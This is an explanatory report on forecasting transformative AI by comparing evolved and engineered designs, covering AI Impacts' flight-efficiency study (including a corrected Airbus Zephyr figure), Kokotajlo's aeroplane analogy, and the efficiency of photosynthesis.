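# Comparing evolution with engineering to forecast artificial intelligence

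## Why compare evolution with engineering

Evolution and human engineers have solved many of the same problems. Birds and aircraft fly, leaves and solar panels capture sunlight, and eyes and cameras detect light. Engineers caught up with nature on some of these problems long ago, and they have also spent decades trying to build machines that can do what a human brain does. Some people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) try to learn from the older problems whether, how soon and how abruptly engineers will catch up with the brain.

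In this report, a task of this kind is a design problem, a bird's wing is a natural design, and an aircraft is an engineered design. Despite the word "design", natural selection has no designer and no target. Individuals of a species differ, and parents pass some of the differences on. Those whose inherited traits help them survive and breed leave more offspring, so those traits become slightly more common in the next generation. Over many generations this can produce a wing or an eye, but only if each intermediate form helped its bearers leave descendants, or at least did not hurt their chances much. Saying that evolution "worked on" flying is shorthand for this process. An engineer, by contrast, picks a goal, such as range or speed, and tests designs against it.

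Matching the brain would be a one-off event, so forecasters have no earlier instances to count. Someone planning a railway tunnel can estimate how long it will take from how long similar tunnels took, then adjust for the local rock. Forecasters call that starting estimate a base rate, and the set of past cases behind it a reference class. The estimate can depend heavily on which class they choose, since tunnels of the same length may give a different answer from tunnels in the same country. For AI, the proposal is to use as the reference class design problems where engineers have tried to match or outdo what evolution produced, such as wings and eyes.

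The event to forecast also needs a definition. Many AI forecasts concern transformative AI, a term from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that causes a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, reported that most people who encounter the definition imagine something much smaller than it requires. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change after the Industrial Revolution was far larger than those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. Even so, *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reasonably objects that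 it is far from obvious what it would mean for an advance in AI to cause change on that scale.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, while a comparison with nature is about performance. A machine could equal the brain on some measure and still be too expensive to change much, or it could transform the economy while remaining worse than people at many things. A forecaster who uses evidence from wings and eyes therefore needs a further argument to get from performance to transformative AI.

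### The AI Impacts project

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, set out a plan for collecting this evidence in *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (December 2019). The group aimed to find regularities across design problems that might support inferences from evolved intelligence to artificial intelligence. It listed 32 candidate problems, ranging from familiar ones such as flying, swimming, running and jumping to less obvious ones such as adhesiveness, toxicity, heat insulation, liver function and detecting chemicals in the air. For each problem, the researchers planned to identify the best natural and engineered designs they could readily find, collect figures on how well each performs, and trace the engineered designs over time where possible.

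They then wanted to put five questions to the data. The plan does not spell out what each answer would mean for AI, but the connections are fairly easy to draw:

1. How long do engineers take to reach half of nature's best performance, then to match it, double it, triple it and so on? If they usually go from half to double within a few years, a machine with half the brain's ability would be a late warning.
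2. What shape does the engineers' performance curve have around the point where they first match nature? A steady climb gives people time to adjust, and a sudden jump does not.
3. How efficient, per unit of energy or mass, are the first engineered designs that match nature's performance? If they tend to be wasteful, the first machines to equal the brain may cost too much for wide use.
4. Once engineers have an equally good design, how long do they need to find a more efficient one? That would indicate how long the expensive period might last.
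5. How closely do the first equally good engineered designs resemble nature's best? If the resemblance is usually slight, engineers may not need to understand the brain in order to equal it.

The researchers planned to apply any patterns they found to AI, with more confidence the more consistent the patterns were across different problems.

Most of this work remains undone. AI Impacts (2020) completed a comparison of flying animals and machines, and added one more aircraft to it in October 2022. The group seems to have published nothing on the other problems. Its wiki index, *Sitemap*, lists thirteen pages on comparisons of evolution and engineering, twelve on individual flyers and one comparing them. In late 2026 AI Impacts still listed the wider project under *Research in progress*, with a notice that it had no results yet. Even the flight study does not answer the five questions, because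 it compares the energy efficiency of a dozen flyers and does not trace how long engineers took to close the gap with animals. The plan is worth studying mainly because it makes explicit an inference that people tend to draw from a single vivid example, usually the aeroplane.

### From past cases to a forecast

The inference starts with a metric, the quantity on which to compare two designs. Suppose that higher scores are better. (Where lower is better, as with energy used per metre, one can invert the figure and use metres per unit of energy.) Write N for the best natural design's score. Evolution is slow enough that N is effectively constant over the few centuries that matter. Write E(t) for the score of the best engineered design in year t. The performance gap in that year is the ratio E(t)/N, and because such ratios can run from thousandths to thousands, it helps to take the logarithm:

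g(t) = log₁₀(E(t)/N)

The number g gives the gap between engineered and natural performance in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. It is 0 when engineers match nature, −1 when they reach a tenth of nature's performance, and 2 when they reach a hundred times it. Half of nature's performance gives about −0.3 and double gives about 0.3, so the two are equally far from a match. If engineers improve by a constant percentage each year, they therefore take as long to go from half of nature's performance to matching it as from matching it to doubling it. If the two times differ, that is a sign that progress sped up or slowed down as engineers passed nature.

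A forecaster would record the gap and the lags for many problems, then treat intelligence as one more draw from the same distribution. The table does this for five invented problems. All its numbers are made up, and the current year is set to 2020.

| Invented problem | N | E in 2020 | E/N | log₁₀(E/N) | Half of N | Match | Double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0 | 1900 | 1915 | 1925 |
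| Q | 50 | 100 | 2 | 0.3 | 1950 | 1980 | 2020 |
| R | 8 | 800 | 100 | 2.0 | 1960 | 1965 | 1970 |
| S | 40 | 32 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 1970 | not yet | not yet |
| T | 200 | 20 | 0.1 | −1.0 | not yet | not yet | not yet |

Engineers have matched nature on three of the five. The median gap is 0.3, so the typical engineered design performs twice as well as nature's, but the gaps spread over three orders of magnitude. Going from half of nature's performance to matching it took engineers 15 years for P, 30 for Q and 5 for R, with a median of 15. If machines reach half of the brain's performance on some agreed metric in 2030, the simplest forecast is that they will match the brain around 2045.

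That forecast is too early because it leaves out S. Engineers reached half of nature's performance on S in 1970 and had still not matched nature fifty years later, so the lag is more than 50 years. Including S puts the median midway between 15 and 30, at 22.5 years, and moves the forecast to about 2052, with a range from 2035 to some time after 2080. Counting only the cases where engineers have already matched nature makes them look faster than they are. T adds nothing to the lag estimate because engineers have not yet reached half of nature's performance on it, but it still belongs in the count of gaps.

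The width of the range matters as much as its middle. If the four lags had been nearly constant, say 14, 15, 16 and 17 years, the same method would have given a forecast worth planning around. Because the lags run from 5 years to more than 50, the forecast is little better than a guess.

### What the inference takes for granted

Drawing conclusions about the brain from the table requires three assumptions: the metrics are comparable, the choice of cases favours neither side, and intelligence resembles the problems in the table.

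It is hard to find a fair metric for comparing evolution with engineering. Animals fly farther than machines per unit of energy, but machines lead if distance is multiplied by the flyer's weight, and both are sensible measures of efficiency. AI Impacts also notes that none of the animals or machines it compared was optimized purely for efficient flight, and for that reason among others it treats its results as weak evidence. gavintaylor, a reader with experience of bio-inspired design, raised the same difficulty in a January 2020 comment on AI Impacts' *Comparing naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019), a forum copy of the plan. He pointed out that organisms have to use organic chemistry at ordinary temperatures, and that many assemble and reproduce themselves from whatever they can collect. He expected biology to do best on efficiency, because resources are nearly always scarce.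 If he is right, problems scored on efficiency will favour nature, problems scored on raw speed or strength will favour engineers, and an average over both will mostly reflect how many of each the compiler included.

For the brain, it is not even clear what to measure. A pocket calculator beats any human at arithmetic, and no single test score measures intelligence the way metres per joule might measure flight. One candidate is the amount of computation, which computer scientists count in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and a machine's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second, written FLOP/s. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting its internal numbers over many examples until its outputs improve, and the total FLOP this takes is the system's training compute. A thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would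 perform roughly 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

An advantage of computation is that people can count it and track it over time. AI Impacts estimated that the world's specialised AI chips could together perform about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in early 2023, though this is probably their maximum speed, not their typical one. *Our latest work*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, lists a finding that new AI computing capacity worldwide is doubling every nine months, a pace that would multiply it by ten in about two and a half years. But computation is an input, and two systems with the same training compute can differ greatly in what they can do, much as two aircraft can burn the same amount of fuel and fly different distances. Forecasters who use estimates of the brain's own computation, known as biological anchors, therefore have to argue separately that computation predicts performance.

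The choice of cases can also mislead. For *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), AI Impacts picked its entries "informally", included several aircraft for reasons it could no longer recall, and left out microdrones because it found no data on them. In the original version, an albatross scored better than every machine on the weight-adjusted metric. AI Impacts added only one aircraft in 2022, a solar-powered one, and it put engineers ahead. If a single entry can reverse the result for one problem, a distribution over dozens of problems depends heavily on how thoroughly someone searched for the best example on each side.

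The list of problems is also biased, because a design problem is defined as one that both evolution and engineers have solved to some degree. This excludes anything engineers have attempted and failed at completely, though AI Impacts did include liver function and breathing, where one would not expect machines to do well. Several entries also overlap. Flying, hovering, travelling quickly and travelling long distances share much of their physics and many of their machines, so a forecaster who counted them as four independent cases would be too confident in any pattern they had in common.

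Intelligence plainly resembles everything else on the list in one respect, which is that nature already provides a working example. AI Impacts begins its case that superhuman AI is physically feasible by observing that human brains already exist, just as birds once showed that a heavier-than-air flyer was possible. But a natural example doesn't show when people will build their own version, and people watched birds for a very long time before anyone flew an aeroplane.

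Kokotajlo gives a stronger version of the argument in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*. He argues that the brain's complexity, mystery and efficiency are almost no evidence that transformative AI will be hard to build, because evolution typically makes things complex and efficient even where a simple, wasteful design would serve human purposes nearly as well or better. This counters a common argument for long delays, but it doesn't establish that the delay will be short. It also depends on brains resembling other products of evolution, such as wings. Someone who thinks that minds, unlike wings, work because of their complexity will not be persuaded by a claim about what evolution typically does.

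More data would help with the first two assumptions. Researchers can try several metrics, search harder for the best designs and include problems where engineering has not yet matched evolution. Measuring all 32 problems would help much less with the third, because none of them is the problem of building a mind. Researchers could partly check that assumption by treating narrower mental abilities, such as recognising a face or controlling a limb, as design problems in their own right. This would show whether the lags for what brains do fall within the range for what wings, hearts and eyes do, or well outside it.

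## Flight

Flight is the only comparison that AI Impacts finished, and it is also the example people use most often when they argue about AI by analogy. AI Impacts (2020) scored flyers on two metrics. The first is distance per unit of energy, in metres per kilojoule (m/kJ). A kilojoule is about the energy in a quarter of a raspberry. The second is mass times distance per unit of energy, in kilogram-metres per joule (kg·m/J). If two aircraft cover the same distance on the same energy and one is twice as heavy, they score the same on the first metric and the heavier one scores double on the second.

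### The original comparison

The researchers began with the Boeing 747-400 airliner, the wandering albatross and the monarch butterfly. Both animals travel very long distances but have very different bodies. All three flyers were surprisingly close on the second metric. The researchers then looked for machines built to save fuel. They found the Spirit of Butts' Farm, a model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic on less than a gallon of fuel, and the Gossamer Albatross, a pedal-powered aircraft that crossed the English Channel. They report no similar search for efficient animals, so they ended up comparing two animals with nine machines. That probably favoured the machines, since nine candidates give more chances of a good result than two.

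Where an input was uncertain, such as whether to use an aircraft's take-off or landing weight, the researchers calculated a pessimistic and an optimistic score. The table gives both scores for eight of the eleven original entries.

| Flyer | Distance per energy (m/kJ) | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 100,000–600,000 | 0.065–0.36 |
| Wandering albatross | 240 | 1.4–3.0 |
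| Spirit of Butts' Farm | 32 | 0.086–0.16 |
| Gossamer Albatross | 2.0–4.6 | 0.19–0.46 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.080–0.18 | 0.022–0.061 |
| Vickers Vimy | 0.025–0.050 | 0.081–0.25 |
| P-51 Mustang | 0.073–0.092 | 0.25–0.50 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.0021 | 0.39–0.83 |

*Flights of wonder*, the post that announced the results, summarised them as "Evolution mostly won". On the first metric, the monarch butterfly beat the best machine, the model aeroplane, by a factor of 3,000 to 20,000. On the second, the albatross beat the best machine, the 747, by a factor of about 2 to 8.

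The scores also spanned more than eight orders of magnitude on the first metric but fewer than two on the second. In the original version of the study, AI Impacts took the narrower spread as some evidence that this band of performance is "natural for some reason", so neither engineers nor evolution could easily do much better with more effort.

In October 2022 AI Impacts added the Airbus Zephyr S, an uncrewed solar-powered aircraft, with scores of 1,490 m/kJ and 111.7 kg·m/J. The Zephyr put engineers ahead of the albatross in mass times distance per unit of energy. AI Impacts described this lead as two orders of magnitude, but its figures give a factor of between 37 and 80. In distance per unit of energy, the monarch's lead shrank to a factor of about 200. The page no longer included the remark about a natural band, which the Zephyr fell far outside.

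### The error in the Zephyr figure

The new score comes from a calculation in AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022). The aircraft carries 24 kg of lithium-ion batteries that store 435 watt-hours per kilogram, for a total of about 37.6 megajoules (MJ). In the summer of 2022 it flew 56,000 km. Dividing this distance by 37.6 MJ gives 1,490 m/kJ, and multiplying by the aircraft's mass of 75 kg gives 111.7 kg·m/J.

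But 37.6 MJ is what the battery holds when full, and the aircraft used far more than that. As The War Zone's *Army’s Zephyr Drone Is Still Aloft After 50 Days* (2022) explains, sunlight charges the batteries during the day and they power the aircraft overnight. The U.S. Army's *APNT/Space CFT concludes high altitude experimentation* (2022) gives the length of the flight as 64 days, with 1,500 flight hours and more than 30,000 nautical miles. AI Impacts therefore counted one charge out of about sixty, and none of the electricity that the motors drew from the solar cells in daylight. (Its page also gives the length as 26 days, which was the previous record. That slip does no harm, because the duration does not enter the calculation.)

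The error makes the score depend on how long the aircraft stays up. If the flight had ended after 32 days, at half the distance, the same calculation would have given half the efficiency for the same aircraft.

Basic mechanics gives an independent check. An aircraft in level flight at a steady speed needs an upward force, lift, equal to its weight. Its weight is its mass m times g, the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.81 m/s². Moving through the air also creates drag, a backward force that the engine has to overcome. The lift-to-drag ratio, L/D, is the number of newtons of lift the aircraft gets for each newton of drag. Since lift equals weight, the drag is:

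D = mg / (L/D)

Flying a distance d against this drag takes work equal to D × d. Engines and propellers waste some of the energy they draw, so if a fraction η of it ends up as useful work, the aircraft has to spend E = D × d / η. Substituting for D and rearranging gives the second metric:

m × d / E = η × (L/D) / g

The left side is mass times distance per unit of energy. The right side contains only a constant, the lift-to-drag ratio and the efficiency, which cannot exceed 1. *Extreme Endurance Migration* (Hedenström, 2010) uses essentially the same relation for birds, in which the cost of transport (the force needed to push an animal forward divided by its weight) is the inverse of the lift-to-drag ratio.

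For the Zephyr to score 111.7 kg·m/J with perfectly efficient motors, its lift-to-drag ratio would have to be 111.7 × 9.81, or nearly 1,100. This ratio is also the distance an aircraft can glide for each metre of height it loses, so such a Zephyr could glide almost 1,100 km from a height of one kilometre with its motors off. An albatross has a ratio of about 20, and the best sailplanes about 70. A tailwind can raise a score above the limit set by the lift-to-drag ratio, because the metric counts distance over the ground, but no wind pattern could plausibly multiply the score by ten or more over two months of flying back and forth.

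The aircraft's energy use can be estimated roughly, though this estimate is unpublished. The 1,500 flight hours contain about 62.5 nights. One full battery charge per night comes to 2,350 MJ, and if the aircraft used as much again in daylight, the total is 4,700 MJ. Over 56,000 km, that gives about 12 m/kJ and 0.9 kg·m/J, less than a hundredth of the published score. The true figure could be twice as high if the batteries were only half empty each morning, or somewhat lower if the aircraft used more power by day to climb. Either way, the product of efficiency and lift-to-drag ratio is around 9 to 18, which is believable.

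That correction removes the reversal. The Zephyr comes out just above the 747 and below the albatross. On distance per unit of energy, the model aeroplane is again the best machine, and the monarch's lead is again a factor of 3,000 to 20,000.

### Wind power

One possible defence of the published figure is that it treats the albatross and the Zephyr alike. AI Impacts states that it did not count the energy its entries drew from air currents or sunlight, so the figure excludes both the albatross's wind energy and the Zephyr's solar energy.

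The albatross gets much of the energy for its flight from the wind. *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight* (Fernandez, 2020) divides an average ground speed of 12 metres per second by the roughly 50 watts of food energy that a flying albatross burns, which gives 240 m/kJ. The speed comes from *Flight speed and performance of the wandering albatross with respect to wind* (Richardson, Wakefield and Phillips, 2018), which tracked albatrosses soaring on the winds of the Southern Ocean. Without wind, 50 watts would not keep the bird up. *Flying at No Mechanical Energy Cost* (Sachs, Traugott and colleagues, 2012) calculates that an 8.5 kg albatross with a lift-to-drag ratio of 20 needs 81 watts of mechanical power to fly at 70 km/h. Muscles turn only a fraction of food energy into mechanical work, so the bird would have to burn several times 81 watts to do this by flapping.

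Albatrosses can fly without flapping by drawing energy from the wind. Sachs and colleagues showed how by fitting precise satellite trackers to twenty albatrosses in the Kerguelen archipelago. The birds repeat a loop that takes about 15 seconds. An albatross climbs into the wind from near the sea surface, turns at a height of up to about 15 metres, descends with the wind behind it, and turns back into the wind just above the water. Wind is weak at the surface and stronger higher up, so the bird gains more speed from the wind in the upper turn than it loses in the lower one. In one recorded loop, the bird's mechanical energy rose by about 360 per cent from its lowest point. Over a whole loop, the net energy gained from the wind roughly offsets the losses to drag. In still air, no bird could keep this up without flapping (*Optimal dynamic soaring trades off energy harvest and directional flight*).

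The monarch's score also depends partly on air currents. For the optimistic estimate, AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* (2020) assumes that the butterfly soars 85 per cent of the time, a proportion that observers recorded on a particularly good day, and that soaring uses no more energy than resting. The pessimistic estimate assumes that it flaps hard half the time. The inputs are very rough, and the figure for the energy used in flapping comes from a different species of butterfly. University of Toronto Mississauga's *Tactics and Vectors 98/99* gives the inputs some support. It cites calculations that a monarch uses 24 to 31 times as much energy flapping as gliding, and that a flapping monarch at a body temperature of 22 °C burns 4 milligrams of fat an hour. That is about 0.04 watts, close to the 0.035 watts that AI Impacts uses for slow powered flight. On powered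 flight alone, the monarch would score roughly 100,000 to 140,000 m/kJ, so air currents raise its score by at most a factor of six.

AI Impacts left out both wind and sunlight, but its Zephyr figure is still not comparable with the albatross's. The albatross calculation counts all the food the bird burns in flight. The equivalent for the Zephyr is to count all the energy its battery supplied, on all sixty-odd nights, and leave out only the sunlight that powered the motors directly. Calculated this way, the Zephyr's score is about 1.8 kg·m/J, which is within the albatross's range of 1.4 to 3.0.

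The alternative is to count all the energy flyers need to stay up. The Zephyr then scores 0.9. If an albatross had to flap through still air and its muscles turned a quarter of its food into work, it would score 0.25 × 20 / 9.81, or about 0.5. The bar-tailed godwit is a better natural example for this comparison. This shorebird flaps non-stop from Alaska to New Zealand, covering 11,000 km in about eight days. Hedenström estimated that it loses only about 0.42 per cent of its mass per hour, the lowest rate then on record for powered animal flight, and that it uses 11.4 watts in mid-flight. This gives about 1,400 m/kJ and between 0.35 and 0.6 kg·m/J. The range reflects two different lean weights for the bird in the paper, the lighter of which fits the power estimate better.

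| Flyer | As published (kg·m/J) | Food, fuel or battery energy only | All energy needed to stay up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3.0 | 1.4–3.0 | about 0.5 |
| Bar-tailed godwit | not included | 0.35–0.6 | 0.35–0.6 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39–0.83 | 0.39–0.83 | 0.39–0.83 |
| Airbus Zephyr S | 111.7 | about 1.8 | about 0.9 |

The last two columns contain rough estimates, and the albatross and Zephyr figures could easily be off by a factor of two. Still, both rules give similar results. The best machine scores 0.6 to 1.3 times as high as the best animal if only stored energy counts, and 1.5 to 2.6 times as high if all energy counts. On the logarithmic scale, where 0 means a tie, the performance gap is between about −0.2 and 0.4, compared with about 1.7 using the published figures.

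This also suggests that AI Impacts' original remark about a natural band was right. The group had no explanation for the band, but the ceiling formula provides one. Efficiency cannot exceed 1 and practical lift-to-drag ratios reach only the tens, so neither evolution nor engineers have much room on this metric.

### Why small flyers win on distance

Dividing both sides of the ceiling formula by mass gives the first metric:

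d / E = η × (L/D) / (m × g)

For flyers with equally good wings and engines, the distance flown per unit of energy is inversely proportional to mass, so one that weighs a thousand times less flies a thousand times as far on the same energy. Ranking flyers by distance per unit of energy therefore mostly ranks them by weight.

The monarch butterfly and the 747, at opposite ends of the table, show how much this matters. The monarch weighs about 0.6 grams. For the 747, Fernandez (2020) used a range from its empty weight to its maximum take-off weight, 184 to 397 tonnes, which is 300 to 660 million times as much. At the middle of its range of values, the monarch flies about 170 million times as far per kilojoule as the 747. Its smaller mass more than accounts for this, since per kilogram it is only about a third as efficient.

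The difference in weight can account for evolution's 3,000- to 20,000-fold lead over the best machine in distance flown per unit of energy. Fernandez (2020), in *Energy efficiency of The Spirit of Butt's Farm*, gives the model aeroplane's weight as 2.7 kg empty and 5.0 kg with full tanks, which is 4,500 to 8,300 times the weight of a monarch butterfly. If engineers could shrink it to the monarch's 0.6 grams without making it less efficient for its weight, it would fly between 140,000 and 270,000 m/kJ, which is within the monarch's range.

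Engineers probably couldn't match a monarch butterfly's efficiency in a machine its size, so nature may have a real advantage in small flyers. Air behaves as a thicker, stickier fluid at that scale, so small flyers face more drag in proportion to their size. Motors, batteries and joints are also hard to miniaturise. A monarch, which weighs less than a paper clip and achieves about 0.2 kg·m/J, may therefore be a more impressive design than a 747, which achieves 0.6. Testing this would require comparing the monarch with a flying machine of about the same weight, but AI Impacts found no data on microdrones.

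Multiplying by mass still leaves some effect of size. Hedenström reports that across a sample of well-studied birds, the power needed for cruising rises roughly as mass^0.74. At equal speeds, a bird a thousand times heavier therefore needs only about 166 times the power and scores six times as high on the second metric. Larger birds also fly faster, which widens the difference. The resulting advantage for large flyers is modest, and far smaller than the one the first metric gives small flyers. For forecasting, the second metric is the better single measure of the performance gap in flight, but comparing flyers of similar weight is better still.

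### How long engineers took

AI Impacts asked how long engineers take to catch up with nature. Measured against the godwit's 0.35 to 0.6 kg·m/J, and using the middle of each machine's range, the Wright Flyer of 1903 reached about a tenth of nature's efficiency. The Vickers Vimy, a bomber from the end of the First World War, reached between a quarter and a half. The P-51 Mustang, a fighter that first flew in 1940, nearly matched it, and the 747-400 of the late 1980s was level or somewhat ahead. Engineers therefore came close to nature's efficiency within about forty years of their first powered flights, but the first machine in the table to clearly match it came some 85 years after the Wright Flyer. Efficiency rose by a factor of about 15 between the Wright Flyer and the 747-400, or 3 per cent a year. The table shows no sign of a jump as engineers passed nature, but it can't rule one out,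 since AI Impacts did not look for the most efficient aircraft of each period and could have missed an early leader.

The comparison is very different for endurance. In May 2010, Hedenström wrote that the godwit's journey far outstripped any man-made flying device. The bird had flown for 192 hours, more than double the 82-hour record for continuous flight by an uncrewed aircraft, which an early Zephyr held. Later that year a Zephyr stayed up for two weeks, as the U.S. Army recounts, nearly double the godwit's time, and in 2018 an upgraded one stayed up for almost 26 days. One can object that sunlight refuels the aircraft while nothing refuels the godwit, and that swifts, which feed in the air, stay up for months. But a forecaster in early 2010 who expected the endurance gap to take decades to close, because efficiency had improved slowly, would have been badly wrong.

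### Kokotajlo's argument from the aeroplane

Kokotajlo used the history of flight to ask when a machine becomes possible at all, which is a separate matter from when it becomes efficient. He published *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* in January 2021, at a time when, on his account, the largest artificial neural network was about a thousandth of the size of a human brain. (An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple connected units whose settings adjust during training. Most modern AI consists of such networks.)

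He stages the argument as two parallel debates between Shorty, who expects transformative AI soon, and Longs, who does not. In the AI debate, Shorty holds that the key variables are the size of the network and the length of its training. Once people can afford to train a network as big as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime, working out the details should take no more than a few years. Longs replies that brains differ from artificial networks in many ways, that nobody knows which differences matter, and that evolution needed billions of generations. In the other debate, set in the late 1800s, Shorty holds that the key variable for flying machines is the engine's power-to-weight ratio. Once engines beat bird muscle on that ratio, an aeroplane should follow within a few years. Longs replies that nobody understands how birds soar or steer.

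Kokotajlo argues that Shorty was right about flight. He says he suspected that power-to-weight was the key factor before he had any data, and that halfway through his first draft he confirmed that the ratio for the Wright Flyer's engine was close to that of bird muscle. An assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, then collected figures for engines from before and after 1903. Plotted over time, they show power-to-weight improving steadily and powered flight arriving at about the point where engines matched birds. Kokotajlo concludes that the decade in which the aeroplane was invented depended on engines, although insight and experiment determined who invented it.

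His explanation is that an abundance of the key variable makes the design problem easier. He claims that more power increases the number of designs that work, so engineers need less insight to find one, and he expects the same of larger networks and longer training. He does not claim that scaling up a bad design makes it work, and he grants that Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have failed even with an engine a hundred times as powerful.

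The second half of the essay is about what a forecaster can infer from the brain's properties. Kokotajlo argues that human brains would look just as intricate even if a very simple network, ten times their size and trained for ten times as long, were enough for transformative AI. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and would hardly fit through the birth canal. A childhood ten times longer would leave more time for predators or accidents to kill the child. Evolution was already testing millions of individuals over millions of generations, so clever refinements required almost no extra trials. An animal born without instincts might learn very well and still fail to reproduce, so much of the brain's complexity may serve to direct its abilities toward survival and reproduction.

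An observation counts against a hypothesis only to the extent that it would be less likely if the hypothesis were true. Someone might give even odds that a simple, oversized network would be enough, and think that brains would be complex with a probability of 95 per cent if it would and 99 per cent if it would not. Seeing that brains are complex should then lower their confidence that such a network would be enough from 50 per cent to 49. If they instead think that evolution would have produced simple brains half the time whenever simple brains worked, their confidence should drop to about 34 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the disagreement is mostly about whether the 95 per cent or the 50 per cent figure is closer to the truth, and Kokotajlo's reasons make 95 more plausible.

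Kokotajlo allows that there could be a better argument for long delays. It would have to name a property of the brain and show that transformative AI needs it and that engineers will not work it out soon after they have enough computing power. His example is data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. A machine that learns slowly might be fine for driving trucks, where data is plentiful, but hopeless at running a company, where mistakes are expensive and conditions change before it has learned enough. If data efficiency also improves only slowly as networks grow, the delay could be long. Kokotajlo calls this a good argument but does not accept it, partly because he had not checked its premises and partly because he thinks someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly about energy efficiency or flight control.

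### How far the aeroplane supports him

The corrected efficiency figures support part of this. The first aeroplanes flew despite being about ten times less efficient than a godwit, as Kokotajlo's argument requires. His broader statement, that aeroplanes did not need to come anywhere near the energy efficiency of birds, is true of 1903 but misleading about later aircraft. He cites AI Impacts' table, but the huge differences there are in distance per unit of energy and mainly reflect weight. By the second metric, a modern airliner is about as efficient as a flapping bird. Airlines would not have changed the world with the Wright Flyer's fuel consumption. If AI follows the same course, the first machine to match the brain may be inefficient and arrive early, but the economic transformation may have to wait for a more efficient one.

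Kokotajlo's claim about engines is weaker than the graph makes it look. In level flight, the power a flyer needs per kilogram is g × speed / (η × L/D), where η is propulsive efficiency and L/D is the lift-to-drag ratio, so a slow aircraft with a high L/D can fly with a weak engine. Kokotajlo notes in an appendix that human muscle at its peak has about a tenth of the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle, yet the Gossamer Albatross crossed the English Channel powered by a cyclist. Matching bird muscle was therefore never a physical requirement for flight. Builders may have needed roughly that ratio with the materials and aerodynamics of 1903, but better knowledge could have reduced the power required. Gliders need no engine, and still nobody built one that could carry a person reliably until the nineteenth century, so at least for unpowered flight, the obstacle was something other than engines.

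ai dan, a writer on the forum LessWrong, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the Wright brothers, who studied birds, developed simple models of lift, tested them in wind tunnels and built new gliders from the results before they built an aeroplane. Kokotajlo can answer that someone else would have done this work within a few years once engines were good enough. He may well be right, but a single invention on a single date cannot separate the two explanations, because engines and knowledge of flight were improving together.

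To show how surplus power makes flight easy, he described a U-shaped craft with a low centre of gravity and a rotor on each tip. He later conceded that the low centre of gravity would not keep it steady. Small drones with several rotors do fly by using power in place of good wings, but they stay level only because sensors and a computer keep correcting the motors. Extra power removed the need for good wings but did not solve the problem of control.

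Hindsight is a more serious difficulty. Kokotajlo guessed the key variable before he saw the data, but he already knew when aeroplanes had arrived and roughly what they looked like. A forecaster in 1880 would have had to pick power-to-weight over wing shape, materials and steering without that knowledge. Anyone applying the lesson to AI is in the same position. Kokotajlo admits that the essay does not argue for size and training time as the key variables, and that he left both terms vague on purpose. Unlike engine power, brain size has no agreed unit that would also apply to a computer program.

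Forecasters may know the right variables and still be unable to predict when a technology will arrive. Stars are a natural example of nuclear fusion releasing energy steadily, and physicists have known for decades that a reactor must keep its fuel hot and dense enough for long enough. They have improved enormously on those quantities, but no fusion plant yet supplies electricity to a grid. Although fusion falls outside the reference class because evolution did not design stars, it has a natural example, a short list of key variables, and steady progress on them, which are the same features that made Shorty confident about flight.

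Kokotajlo himself calls the aeroplane weak evidence for short timelines. He wanted a more thorough investigation of other attempts to build something with an obvious biological counterpart, and thought the evidence would be strong if flight turned out to be typical of them.

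## Capturing sunlight

A leaf and a solar panel are easier to compare than a bird and an aircraft. Both collect sunlight over a surface, so they can be compared by efficiency, the share of incoming energy they turn into something useful. Engineers are ahead of evolution here by a much wider margin than in flight. It is hard to say when they took the lead, because a leaf makes sugar and a solar cell makes electricity, and the date depends on how one compares the two outputs.

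### From sunlight to sugar

Photosynthesis uses the energy of light to turn carbon dioxide and water into sugar. *Improving Photosynthetic Efficiency for Greater Yield* (Zhu, Long and Ort, 2010) calculates the smallest possible energy loss at each step for C3 plants, which include wheat, rice and soybean, and C4 plants, which include maize and sugar cane. It slightly revises the analysis in *What is the maximum efficiency with which photosynthesis can convert solar energy* (Zhu, Long and Ort, 2008). The table gives the percentage of the original energy that remains after each loss.

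| Loss | Left in C3 plants (%) | Left in C4 plants (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Light of unusable wavelengths | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Reflection and transmission | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Excess photon energy lost as heat | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| Thermodynamic limit | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| Making sugar | 12.6 | 8.5 |
| Photorespiration | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| Respiration | 4.6 | 6.0 |

Plants lose more than half the energy in sunlight at the first step, because they can use only wavelengths of about 400 to 700 nanometres. A healthy leaf reflects or lets through about a tenth of this usable light. Light comes in units called photons. A blue photon carries 75 per cent more energy than a red one, but chlorophyll, the green pigment that absorbs them, quickly loses the extra energy as heat. Thermodynamics then limits how much of the remaining energy can do chemical work.

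C3 and C4 plants capture carbon dioxide differently. The enzyme that captures it, Rubisco, also binds oxygen, and C3 plants use energy to deal with the result, a process called photorespiration. C4 plants concentrate carbon dioxide around the enzyme, which means making sugar takes more energy but removes that loss. Both kinds burn some of their sugar to grow and stay alive.

Real crops do much worse than 4.6 or 6 per cent. Zhu and colleagues analysed a soybean crop grown in Illinois in 2002 that turned about 1.5 per cent of the energy in the sunlight it intercepted into plant matter. Its leaves intercepted 89 per cent of the usable light over the season, and 60 per cent of the plants' energy went into the beans. Multiplying these shares shows that about 0.8 per cent of the energy in the sunlight ended up in the harvest.

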